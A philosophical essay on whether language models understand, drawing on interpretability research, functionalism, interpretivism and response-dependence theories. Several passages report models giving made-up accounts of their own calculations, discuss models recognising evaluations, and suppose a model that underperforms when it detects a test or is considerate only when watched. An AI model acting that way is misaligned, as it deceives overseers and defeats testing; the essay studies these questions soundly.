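The activity in one layer of a network is a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Many researchers think a feature is a direction in this space. For example, the further the point lies along the direction for a bridge, the more strongly the network represents the bridge. Networks seem to fit in more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly, which works because only a few features matter at any time. The overlap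 prevents researchers from finding a feature by watching a single neuron, so they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to redescribe the activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for countries, computer code, expressions of emotion and one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in images, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

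Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature works much like a concept, because it gathers many descriptions under one representation and affects what the model writes. They add that training preserves features that help with prediction, which gives each feature a function it can perform badly. On this view, the model misapplied a concept when it claimed to be a bridge, and was not just behaving oddly.

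State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts the way the facts do. In the simplest case, activity along the bridge direction produces activity along the directions for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937", through connections learned in training. This is a rather limited kind of understanding, since an ordinary database also links a bridge to a city and a date. The network's link is more useful because it joins features that respond to many descriptions, so it works however someone words the question. Beckmann and Queloz give a better example, in which the facts keep changing.

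### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color, so a list of the moves so far doesn't directly show which color is on which square. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games that started with an opening they had left out of the training data. Games with that opening make up a quarter of all possible games.

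To find out how, they used probing. A probe is a separate program that receives only the network's internal activity and has to guess some fact, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. Researchers train the probe on positions where they know the answer, then test it on new ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

> w · x + b

where x is the list of activity values, w is a direction that the probe has learned and b is a constant. A positive result means that the feature is present. Linear probes for black and white did badly, but more complicated probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes were almost perfect if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead. The network represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

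A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a probe could mislead by recovering the list of moves from the network's activity, learning the rules of Othello during its own training and computing the board position itself.

Researchers use interventions to test whether a model uses the internal state that a probe has found. They change that state and check whether the output changes to match. When Li and colleagues switched the represented color of a disc, Othello-GPT produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is hard to explain unless the network was using an internal representation of the board to produce its moves.

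How much of its internal board the network uses depends on its training. In a version trained on random games, the choice of move depended mostly on the squares that made the move legal. In a version trained on championship games, it also depended on distant squares, as it does for expert players. Both versions are small networks that deal only with a game whose rules are fixed. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simple shortcuts were then enough.

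Good predictions don't guarantee a good internal model. Chen and colleagues describe a system that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi routes in 2024. It predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. Vafa's team drew on a theorem about formal languages to test the system. If two routes end at the same corner, the same onward journeys are possible after both, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for each.

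Someone who cares only about predicting ordinary routes could say that this system understands the city's streets fairly well. On a mechanistic account it doesn't, because it has no consistent representation of how the streets connect. A functionalist who considers more abilities would probably agree, since an impossible map would likely cause trouble when a road is closed.

### From a table to a rule

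Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. The main example is a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on part of the addition table for a 113-hour clock. The network first memorized the training data, and soon got nearly every sum in it right but most other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

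The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It represents a number *a* by the angle A = 2πa/113, the position of an hour hand on the clock, and represents *b* by a matching angle B. It then combines the two with a formula from school trigonometry:

> cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A hand that goes all the way round returns to its starting point, so the network never has to subtract 113. It gives each possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly

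> score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over five values of *k*, each acting like a clock hand that turns at a different speed. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With *k* = 1 alone, the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. Faster hands separate neighboring numbers better but also give high scores to some wrong answers farther away. Those wrong answers differ from hand to hand, so only the right answer scores well on all five.

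Nanda and colleagues also disabled parts of the network at different stages of training to see what each part contributed. The rule had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorized answers. Accuracy jumped as the network lost those answers. It lost them because training penalized large connection strengths, and storing answers one by one requires more of these than using the rule does. The same network had changed from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION, the program that calculates each fall from a formula.

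A functionalist can accept that the network came to understand, because it became able to do new sums. But if the researchers had trained it on the complete table, it would have scored 100% both before and after any such change, and only someone who looked inside the network could have told that anything had improved.

Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding "crystallized" because the rule is fixed once training ends. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new rule for a new kind of problem. They considered models weak at this, citing the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples. Models have since become much better at these puzzles. On a mechanistic account, higher scores are only indirect evidence of fluid understanding, and researchers would still need to find out how the models infer the rules.

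### Many mechanisms at once

The clock network ended up with one neat rule, but Beckmann and Queloz describe large models as a "motley mix" of memorized text, shortcuts and general rules that work in parallel with little central control. When a Claude model completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely.

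Worse mechanisms can also override good ones. Researchers have found a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one computation) that correctly handles the logical form of syllogisms. The model is still less likely to accept a valid syllogism when its premises are absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations", because other mechanisms respond to the content.

Beckmann and Queloz think this is the main difference between models and people. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice and override them, and they try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. Models have no comparable drive towards simplicity, so a correct answer from a model is a weaker sign of understanding than the same answer from a person. The contrast may be less sharp, since people also judge syllogisms partly by whether they believe the conclusions. Still, the contrast means that someone with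 a mechanistic account should ask whether a model used understanding on a particular task, rather than expect one verdict for the whole model.

Addition shows that a model can give a misleading account of its own mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, followed several routes at once rather than recalling a memorized answer or using the method taught in school. One route estimated the size of the answer, at about 92 according to Beckmann and Queloz, and another worked out that the last digit was 5. Together these give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

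When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding.

A judge who trusted this explanation would be wrong about the model's method, but not necessarily about whether it had reasoned, since combining a good estimate with the correct last digit is a sound way to add. The explanation was also a good account of the school method of adding on paper. It shows that the model can explain that method, which is a separate ability from the one it used to get 95.

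Other explanations were worse. Asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. But when it needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal activity, which included a representation of the square root of 64. Because invented reasoning can look as convincing as honest reasoning, it is best to treat written reasoning as a hypothesis about what the model did, which researchers can sometimes check.

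In one such check, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A model could have memorized the answer, Austin. The researchers found internal activity representing Texas between the question and the answer, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude reached its answer in two steps. An interpreter who had only the conversation could not have ruled out memorization.

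### Representing the world and acting in it

Goldstein and Levinstein defend the more general claim that language models have robust internal representations of the world. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, so *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* takes conditions from several competing theories and argues that models meet all of them. The state must carry information about something and affect what the system does, and Othello-GPT's internal state for the board meets both conditions.

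Other theories require the relations among a model's internal states to match the relations among the things they represent. Researchers found that Llama-2, which learned from text alone, has an internal arrangement of cities and landmarks that closely matches a real map. Similarly, after seeing examples that paired words for reds with their numerical color codes, GPT-3 could find the right codes for blues. A further condition is that a selection process, such as evolution, gave the states their function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training qualifies because it keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors.

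They also require that the states contribute to recognizable reasoning, but the evidence for this is more mixed. The clock network supports their case, but they mention research suggesting that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Their argument is strong against the view that models represent nothing, but it is less useful for judging how much a model represents on a given subject, or how well.

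Having beliefs and desires requires stable dispositions to act as well as representations of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have such dispositions. Coding agents, which are models that write and run software, can break a goal into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But their goals come from a user's instructions, and small changes in wording can alter what a model does. One response is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. These responses can't both be right, and Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models' behavior is.

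The open question matters less for understanding than for belief and desire. The version of Othello-GPT that learned from random games was not trained to prefer winning moves to losing ones. It could still represent the board and use that representation to find legal moves. This is a modest understanding of the game without any desire to win.

### Does interpretation need behavior?

One objection to mechanistic accounts is that an internal representation might do nothing, as when someone's brain represents Newton's law but they constantly misapply it. Beckmann and Queloz avoid this problem by requiring that a representation affect the model's behavior, which interventions can test. Chen and colleagues ask whether this requirement makes the account depend on abilities after all. It does to some extent, since a representation now counts only if it helps the system do something. But the account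 still isn't purely dispositional, because it distinguishes the two programs for the 113-hour clock even though both use their internal states to produce every answer.

Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal evidence can't show which mental state a model has unless researchers also study its behavior in many different situations. A probe finds only what someone has thought to look for. The first linear probes for Othello failed because researchers looked for black and white discs, which is how people think of them. A probe that seems to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true might instead detect whether experts widely believe it. One early probe of this kind stopped working when the sentences contained negations.

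Friedman and Duede also distinguish believing something from accepting it for a practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing the defense, without believing it. Both states guide what she says and does, so a probe that seems to detect one could easily be detecting the other. Telling them apart requires changing the evidence and the practical stakes and seeing what she does. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where critics of a narrow focus on brain circuits pointed out that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

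They are right that researchers need behavior to identify internal states. Li and colleagues could tell that they had found Othello-GPT's representation of the board only because changing it changed the model's moves. The taxi study's evidence was also behavioral, since the researchers reconstructed the model's internal map from sequences of its predictions. But this doesn't mean that understanding consists in behavior, just as a disease doesn't consist in the symptoms doctors often need to find it.

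Interpreting a model's behavior can also depend on examining its internals. In the addition example, the model's correct answer and its explanation both fitted the method taught in school. Researchers had to look at its internal computation to find that it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately. Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability is worth pursuing but doubt that it will provide most of the answers people need about models. For questions about safety and trust, they would rather study what models do in varied conditions and leave aside whether models have mental states.

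### How much researchers can see

The methods also have limits. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their methods captured only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what they saw might come from their tools rather than the model. They needed several hours to make sense of a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers also disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses, because some apparent features may be statistical accidents.

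Newer tools have not removed this worry. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. The new version finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, partly because it discards noisy data and filters out spurious concepts. Anyone who uses such a tool to credit a model with a concept has to be confident that the filter worked.

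Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Jack Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). He wrote that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on safety work that can be useful within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text have done better. Anthropic uses some of them to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defense.

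One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who judge a model by what it writes will therefore miss more of how it reaches its answers. The tools for examining a model's internals still give only a partial view.

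A mechanistic account could still be true, since understanding could depend on facts that are hard to discover. But someone who holds such an account should usually be less certain about whether a model understands something than someone who goes by test scores. There is fairly good evidence about how some models represent Othello boards, do clock arithmetic and work out the capital of Texas, but much less about whether a current model understands a legal contract or a patient's symptoms.

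### Who decides which mechanism counts?

A complete description of a model's mechanisms wouldn't determine which of them amount to understanding, because people can still disagree about what understanding requires. Suppose three people know exactly how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One says that it understands addition, because its methods reliably give the right answer. Another says that it doesn't, because it has no single rule that covers every sum. A third thinks that understanding two-digit addition requires a grasp of tens and units, and wants to know whether anything in the model represents them.

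Observers still have a role here, because people gave the word "understanding" its meaning by applying it to some cases and not others. The reference-fixing model allows for this much. But once people have settled what they mean, whether a network uses angles to add is a fact about the network. Observers would have a larger role if only the reactions of suitable people who had seen the mechanisms could justify one standard over another. Turing expected people who could see how a machine worked to stop calling it intelligent. On this stronger view, if experts looked at the clock network and dismissed it as "just trigonometry", it wouldn't understand clock arithmetic.

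Someone with a mechanistic account can answer that there are better reasons for choosing a standard. An arithmetic rule handles sums that weren't in the training data, and a coherent map helps when a road is closed. These are good reasons to value one mechanism over another, and they don't involve anyone's reactions. But a functionalist would give the same reasons, because they concern what the mechanism enables a system to do.

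They do not help with the complete table for the 113-hour clock, which never gets a sum wrong. The only argument for the rule in that case is that it captures why the answers come out as they do, and some people will not see why that matters if the answers are the same. A mechanistic account is therefore most open to the objection that it depends on observers' responses where it differs most from an account based on abilities.

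## Could all suitable judges be wrong about a model?

Almost all accounts hold that people's responses help to settle what "understanding" means, but they disagree about whether those responses could all be mistaken together. In 1904 a commission that included a psychologist, a zoo director and a circus manager examined Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then discovered that Hans usually failed unless he could see someone who knew the answer. When Hans reached the right number, people relaxed very slightly without noticing, and he stopped tapping.

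A functionalist can say that the commission missed that Hans could not add without help. On a mechanistic account, it missed that the process behind the taps had nothing to do with numbers. The commission was also mistaken on the reference-fixing model, because Hans lacked whatever property we pick out when we say that a child can add. On all three views, every competent judge could make a similar mistake about a language model.

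According to the transparency model, suitable judges can't all be wrong, because there is nothing for them to be wrong about. Its defender can reasonably say that the commission's conditions were unsuitable, because Hans could see people who knew the answers. But nobody knew that this mattered until Pfungst found that Hans couldn't add. If she introduces a new condition each time such an error is found, she seems to be choosing conditions by how well they detect something that was already there. But if she refuses to introduce any, she may have to say that Hans could add.

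### How an interpreter can make a mistake

Interpretivists face a similar problem. If interpreting people is part of what gives them beliefs, it is hard to see how anyone could interpret them wrongly. Byrne and others raised this objection, and Krzysztof Poslajko's *Folk psychological models and the metaphysics of belief* (2023) presents it as a dilemma. Suppose someone has a belief if and only if an appropriate interpreter would attribute it. If the appropriate interpreter is an ordinary person, her attributions are always right, but ordinary people plainly misjudge each other. If the interpreter is extremely idealized, she can always be right, but the theory then has little to do with how people interpret each other.

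Byrne gives an example that shows why the interpreter would have to be so idealized. You are walking alone through a forest and notice a rabbit in the grass. You show no sign of having seen it and soon forget it. You briefly believed there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who had watched your every movement would not know that. She would have to know what you would have done in other circumstances, such as whether you would have mentioned the rabbit to a hunter around the next bend. No real interpreter has much knowledge of this kind.

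The interpreter can also attribute beliefs that people don't have. A man looks at a cup, says there is a cup on the table and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He may still think the cup is an illusion and be playing along to hide this belief. Byrne therefore also rejects a weaker form of interpretivism, according to which the interpreter may miss some beliefs but never wrongly attributes one.

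Language models are easier to interpret in this respect, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can return to the same point in a conversation and continue it in many different ways, whereas nobody can replay the walk with a hunter added. An interpreter who knows a great deal about what a model would have done is therefore fairly similar to the people who test models. But even they can't try everything, so an interpreter whom no model could mislead remains an idealization.

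Another reply drops the ideal interpreter. In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Curry (2021) says that beliefs depend on people's working ideas of what a believer is like, not on their judgments about who fits those ideas. In Curry's example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia, and she concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. Her idea of that belief includes refusing burgers when alone and meaning what one says about factory farms. George does neither, so her judgment about him is wrong even though her idea of the belief is fine.

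On this version of interpretivism, everyone could be wrong about whether a language model understands something, because everyone could be wrong about how it tends to behave. But they could not be wrong about what understanding requires, because their own idea of understanding sets the standard. If everyone's idea of understanding a contract required only a fluent paraphrase, a model that paraphrased contracts fluently would understand them relative to everyone. A critic who required more would be using a different idea of understanding rather than correcting theirs.

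Poslajko accepts that this makes room for error but objects that it doesn't explain how beliefs depend on interpreters. Someone who thinks beliefs are sentences stored in the brain could agree that we use such ideas to detect them. Two interpreters with different ideas might both be right, but that doesn't explain the dependence either. On some theories of time, the truth of a claim about tomorrow varies with when someone assesses it, but nobody concludes that tomorrow's events depend on the assessor.

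In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) argues that there could be no beliefs without interpreters, because nothing else groups the right dispositions together. Chemistry determines what counts as fructose, and people only named it, but nothing similar unites the disposition to refuse burgers with the disposition to denounce factory farms. Curry thinks our ideas of believers unite them. Poslajko prefers to say that beliefs are patterns of dispositions and that some cases have no definite answer.

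Curry answers the error objection, but in doing so he gives up the idea that judgments determine the facts. Like the functionalist, he holds that whether George or a chatbot has the required dispositions doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### "People judge that it understands because it does"

If a hundred examiners questioned a model separately and all concluded that it understood chemistry, a natural explanation would be that they concluded this because it does understand chemistry. Johnston's missing-explanation argument about the tomato also casts doubt on this explanation.

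The same substitution leaves only the claim that suitable judges judge that the model understands because they would judge that it understands. *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) outlines the same argument about Euthyphro, who could no longer say that the gods love an action because it is pious.

Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, accepts that the argument works against the usual statement of response-dependence and proposes a different one. He compares the change to the move from behaviorism to functionalism. A behaviorist says that being in pain is just being disposed to wince and groan, while a functionalist says that it is being in a state that causes wincing and groaning. For a language model, understanding would then be having some feature that leads suitable judges to say that it understands. The encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence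 Theories* describes the general idea similarly, in terms of a property "in virtue of which" a thing would draw the response.

The explanation is then that the judges say the model understands because it has some feature that leads them to say so. This is not very informative, but it isn't empty, because it would be false if the judges had copied each other's verdicts or if a person had secretly typed the model's answers. Functionalists also have reason to accept such explanations. "It solved the problem because it has the ability to solve such problems" isn't very informative either, and Bradley (2012) argues in *Functionalism and The Independence Problems* that the worry about vacuous explanations is not a serious problem for functionalism.

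The reply saves the transparency model from Johnston's argument, but it puts no limit on what the feature could be. If a confident tone were what persuaded suitable judges, it would be enough for understanding. A defender could object that the feature has to be the one that makes judges respond this way to people who understand. She would then be adopting the reference-fixing model, under which judges could be wrong about which systems have the feature.

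### Block's machine

Block imagined a machine that converses from a database in which programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour. He thought all the intelligence the machine displayed belonged to the programmers.

Under the transparency model, whether the machine understands depends on what judges can see. If they can only converse with it, they will judge that it understands, and so it does. If they can also see the list, most of them will probably say that it doesn't. On a purely dispositional account, the machine has whatever understanding an hour of good conversation requires, though it may lack abilities that would take longer to show. Functionalists for whom the roles of internal states matter can deny that it understands, as can anyone with a mechanistic account. Wheeler can too, because the machine very probably lacks the computational profile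 that human thinkers share.

Interpretivists can either accept or deny that Block's machine understands. Byrne discusses a similar case from Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body by consulting a huge list, and thinks that the Martians may mislead us. Our considered opinion about the body's mental life should be the same if the computer were the size of a brain and sat inside the skull. The programmers in Block's story could mislead us in a similar way. But if the list had come about by sheer coincidence, with no programmers, most people would probably be just as reluctant to say that the machine understood the lines it looked up. This suggests that they object to the looking up itself, and not only to someone else having done the thinking.

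Nobody could build the machine. If its partner had only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn and spoke thirty times, there would be 1000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences of remarks, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Since Proudfoot's criterion applies only in the actual world, it does not imply that the machine is intelligent.

This answer is reasonable if we want a rule for judging machines that people might really meet, but it doesn't address Block's case if we want to know what understanding consists in. Block's point was that something could give all the right replies without understanding them, and the size of the list doesn't make that less conceivable. The size only shows that, in our world, a long and varied conversation is good evidence that something better than a list is producing the replies. That is the inductive explanation of Turing's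 test, which Proudfoot rejects.

The restriction also doesn't help with narrower subjects, because smaller lists exist. Chess programs can use tablebases, which record the outcome of perfect play from every position with seven or fewer pieces. A program with one plays these endings better than any grandmaster, and someone who saw only its moves would probably think it understood the endings deeply. A tablebase could never pass Turing's test, which allows questions about anything, but people often want to know whether a model understands one subject, such as contracts or chemistry.

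### A chameleon that knows when someone is about to look

In *How to Speak of the Colors*, Johnston (1992) imagines a chameleon that is green in the dark but instantly turns bright red when it senses that someone is about to look at it. Everyone who sees it in good light will correctly judge that it is red at that moment, but they will be wrong if they conclude that it was red before they came.

Rhodopsin, the pigment in the retina's rods, behaves similarly. It is crimson until light strikes it, then turns yellow and finally transparent, so it has changed by the time there is enough light to see it properly. But unlike with the chameleon, people can see rhodopsin's original color in very dim light.

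Wright's repaired schema leaves open what color an animal is when nobody can see it. Johnston thinks we can say more, because a thing's dispositions can differ from what it would actually do. A glass cup is fragile even if an angel would make it shatterproof just before it hit the floor, and a gold chalice is not fragile even if an angel would shatter it when it fell. On his account, a thing has a disposition if its intrinsic features would cause the response without such interference. The chameleon's skin is green in the dark because it would look green to anyone who saw it if the animal's shyness didn't interfere.

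Language models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models estimate how likely each one was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real use about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from early 2025, so newer models may well do better. The score measures how well the model recognized tests when asked about them, and doesn't show whether it behaved differently in them.

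A model that does behave differently is like the chameleon. Suppose a model understands a dangerous area of chemistry but gives poor answers whenever it recognizes a test. By the simple schema, it doesn't understand the subject, since no examiner would judge that it did. On Johnston's account, it can still understand the subject, because recognizing the test interferes with a capacity it has. A chatbot that passes difficult questions to a hidden human expert is like his chalice. It would seem to understand chemistry, but the answers would come from outside it.

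The chameleon comparison is harder to apply to character. The chameleon's shyness is not part of its skin, so we can set it aside when we ask what color the skin is. In a model, the same network recognizes the test and answers the questions. We can still set the recognition aside when we ask whether the model knows chemistry, because hiding knowledge is not part of having it. But we can't do so when we ask whether the model is honest or cares about its users. If it is considerate only when it thinks someone is checking, that is good evidence that it lacks a considerate character, rather than a sign that something is interfering with one.

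Byrne describes a subject so perceptive that it would notice any interpreter, however discreet, even one using hidden cameras. It has overwhelming evidence that nobody is observing it, and it believes this. No interpreter can discover that belief, because the subject would lose it as soon as she tried. Current models are much easier to observe undetected. A model may guess that someone will read a conversation later, but it can't perceive a researcher who opens the record the following week. Judges who study records of ordinary use can therefore sometimes discover a state that the model would have lost if it had noticed them observing.

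### Attributions as evidence

Even if all the judges could be wrong, their agreement might still be some evidence. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street defend a position of this kind, which they call "modest inflationism". They think it possible, and even plausible, that everyone who attributes a mind to language models is mistaken, but they also think that such attributions are a reasonable default. If we had written to a pen pal for years and found a coherent view of the world in the replies, we would have good grounds to think that the pen pal had a mind. Learning that it was a machine would not by itself remove those grounds.

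Further evidence can undermine the judgment that a model understands. A tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests should reconsider if the student does no better than chance on everyone else's. *Deflating Deflationism* accepts this kind of reasoning but warns that a failure may have other explanations. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave that answer even when the riddle had been changed to say that the surgeon was a man. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They answer "two", although they know that it was Noah, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

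Facts about how a model works or how engineers trained it can also defeat an attribution, but only if they compete with the mental explanation and explain the behavior better. The objection that a model is "only multiplying matrices" meets neither condition very well. We don't usually think that explaining a person's behavior in terms of neurons shows that the person has no beliefs, and the matrices alone don't help us predict what a model will say next.

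A model trained on people's many accounts of their experiences would say that it is in pain whether or not it felt anything, so facts about its training compete with the explanation that it is in pain. Consciousness may also require a more integrated mind than belief does. For both reasons, on modest inflationism, everyday attributions of consciousness are much weaker evidence than attributions of belief.

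Ordinary talk is evidence about models partly because it helps show what our words refer to. Biologists can tell people that kelp is not a plant, but a theory that excluded most of what people call plants would probably be about something else. Similarly, a theory of belief that rejects most everyday attributions needs a good reason. This argument seems right for long-established uses of a word, but it gives less support to new ones, and people have been talking about language models' beliefs for only a few years. Millions of similar attributions may also have a single cause, such as training that rewards answers people like, so their number adds less evidence than it seems to.

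Modest inflationism doesn't depend on a particular theory of belief. Its defenders say that a model could meet the conditions of a fairly undemanding theory, such as Jerry Fodor's, on which a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right causal role. They allow that human belief may involve more, but they think a model that met Fodor's conditions would still have a real though simpler mental state, which they call "F-belief". A skeptic can accept that models have F-beliefs and still deny that they have beliefs, but she then has to say what F-beliefs lack.

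### What would make each side take it back

Suppose a panel of lawyers questions a language model for several weeks and agrees that it understands contract law. A defender of the transparency model would stop attributing that understanding to it only if she learned something about the lawyers or the conditions under which they judged it, for example that they had seen only its best answers. If she learned that it had found its answers in a list, she would change her mind only if her suitable judges were allowed to see the list.

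An interpretivist would withdraw the judgment that the model understands contracts if its accounts of what a warranty is were incompatible across conversations, so that no stable set of beliefs made sense of what it wrote. On Curry's version of interpretivism, the lawyers would have been right about what understanding a contract involves but wrong about the model's dispositions. Someone who holds the reference-fixing model would withdraw the judgment on learning that the language model lacked whatever makes the lawyers' own thinking a case of understanding. Nobody has yet identified what that is, so she can't say in advance exactly which finding would show that the language model lacks it.

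A functionalist would stop attributing understanding to the model if it misread contracts with unusual clauses that anyone who had understood its earlier answers could handle. She would first have to rule out that it was deliberately performing below its ability, as it might if it had detected the test. Someone with a mechanistic account would withdraw the attribution if researchers found that the model had picked its answers from cues in the wording of the questions, without representing who owed what to whom, even if all its answers had been correct.

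## Which observers should count, and how much should they know?

The lawyers on the imaginary panel know contract law but may know nothing about language models. Turing would have counted that in their favor. He kept experts on machines out of his game because people who can explain a machine's behavior are no longer tempted to call it intelligent. The philosopher David Hume wanted a very different kind of judge in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), though his subject was mainly literature.

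Hume thought that beauty exists only in the feelings of the people who contemplate a thing. He still considered it absurd to put the minor poet John Ogilby on a level with Milton, so he counted only the feelings of good critics. A good critic has sound sense and a taste delicate enough to notice small ingredients. She has practiced her art, compared many works and put aside her prejudices. The joint verdict of such critics is "the true standard of taste and beauty". Hume compared this to the way we call the color that a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's true color, even if color is only "a phantasm of the senses".

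Hume explained delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

A judge with long experience of language models might be like these two tasters. She might notice from conversation alone that a model's answers follow the wording of the questions rather than the terms of the contract, and researchers might later find the mechanism responsible. But the key proved only that the wine contained traces of iron and leather, not that it was otherwise good. Similarly, examining a model's internals can confirm what a perceptive judge has noticed, but people may still disagree about whether a system that works that way understands.

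Turing's preference for ignorant observers is reasonable if being intelligent is a matter of drawing a certain response, because knowledge can spoil that response. Explaining a joke, for example, usually stops people laughing at it, but nobody concludes that the joke was never funny. Knowledge can also correct a response. When Pfungst explained how Clever Hans produced his answers, people who had believed the horse could add learned that they were wrong. It is difficult to say which knowledge spoils a judgment and which corrects it without assuming that there is already a right answer about what the machine understands.

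### How much to tell the judge

The organizers of the panel could allow the lawyers unlimited conversation with the system, so that their judgment doesn't rest on a few lucky answers. They could also tell the lawyers that they are questioning a machine. This might prejudice some of them, but it would also warn them that a system that defines a warranty perfectly may be unable to recognize one, a combination less common in people.

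Test results would help too, because an automated test can put ten thousand unfamiliar contracts to a model, more than any panel could cover in conversation. Finally, the organizers could give the panel everything that researchers know about the model's internal workings, which might reveal that it gets its answers from superficial cues.

Each addition removes a way the lawyers could be fooled, but it also makes their own response less important. Suppose a fully informed lawyer says that the model understands contracts because it represents who owes what to whom and uses this to handle clauses it has never seen. Anyone with a mechanistic account of understanding could accept that reason without consulting her. She would be like the interpreter in Byrne's example, who merely announces a belief that the rest of the theory has already determined.

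She might instead say that she has no such reason and simply finds it natural to say that the model understands. Her response would then help determine whether it does. But a colleague who knew the same facts might not find it natural, and nothing would make one response better than the other.

So a defender of response-dependence faces a dilemma, because judges who know little about the model can be wrong about it, while fully informed judges may only be reporting facts about its abilities or mechanisms.

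Jokes suggest how observers' judgments could matter even when the observers are well informed. A comedy writer can know exactly how a line is built and still have to find out whether an audience laughs. In the same way, informed judges might agree about which systems understand, although nobody could state in advance what those systems have in common apart from that agreement. Curry makes a similar claim about beliefs when he says that only our ideas of believers unite the dispositions that go with a belief. But the comparison with jokes is imperfect. People can find a line funny without being able to give any reason, whereas a lawyer who credited a model with understanding contracts but could point to nothing it did or contained would not convince many people.

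### Why idealize?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what justifies preferring ideal responses to actual ones. He was mainly discussing theories of value, such as the theory that what is good for you is what you would want if fully informed. His argument applies to any property that supposedly depends on the responses of ideal observers.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) explains Enoch's main example, which is about a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to make sure her watch's battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a weak battery could make the watch run slow. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and she would have no reason to charge the battery.

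A longer interview likewise makes sense if there is already a fact about whether the model understands contracts, since the lawyers might miss it in a short one. But if their verdict makes it true that the model understands, it is unclear why a verdict after five weeks should count for more than one after five minutes.

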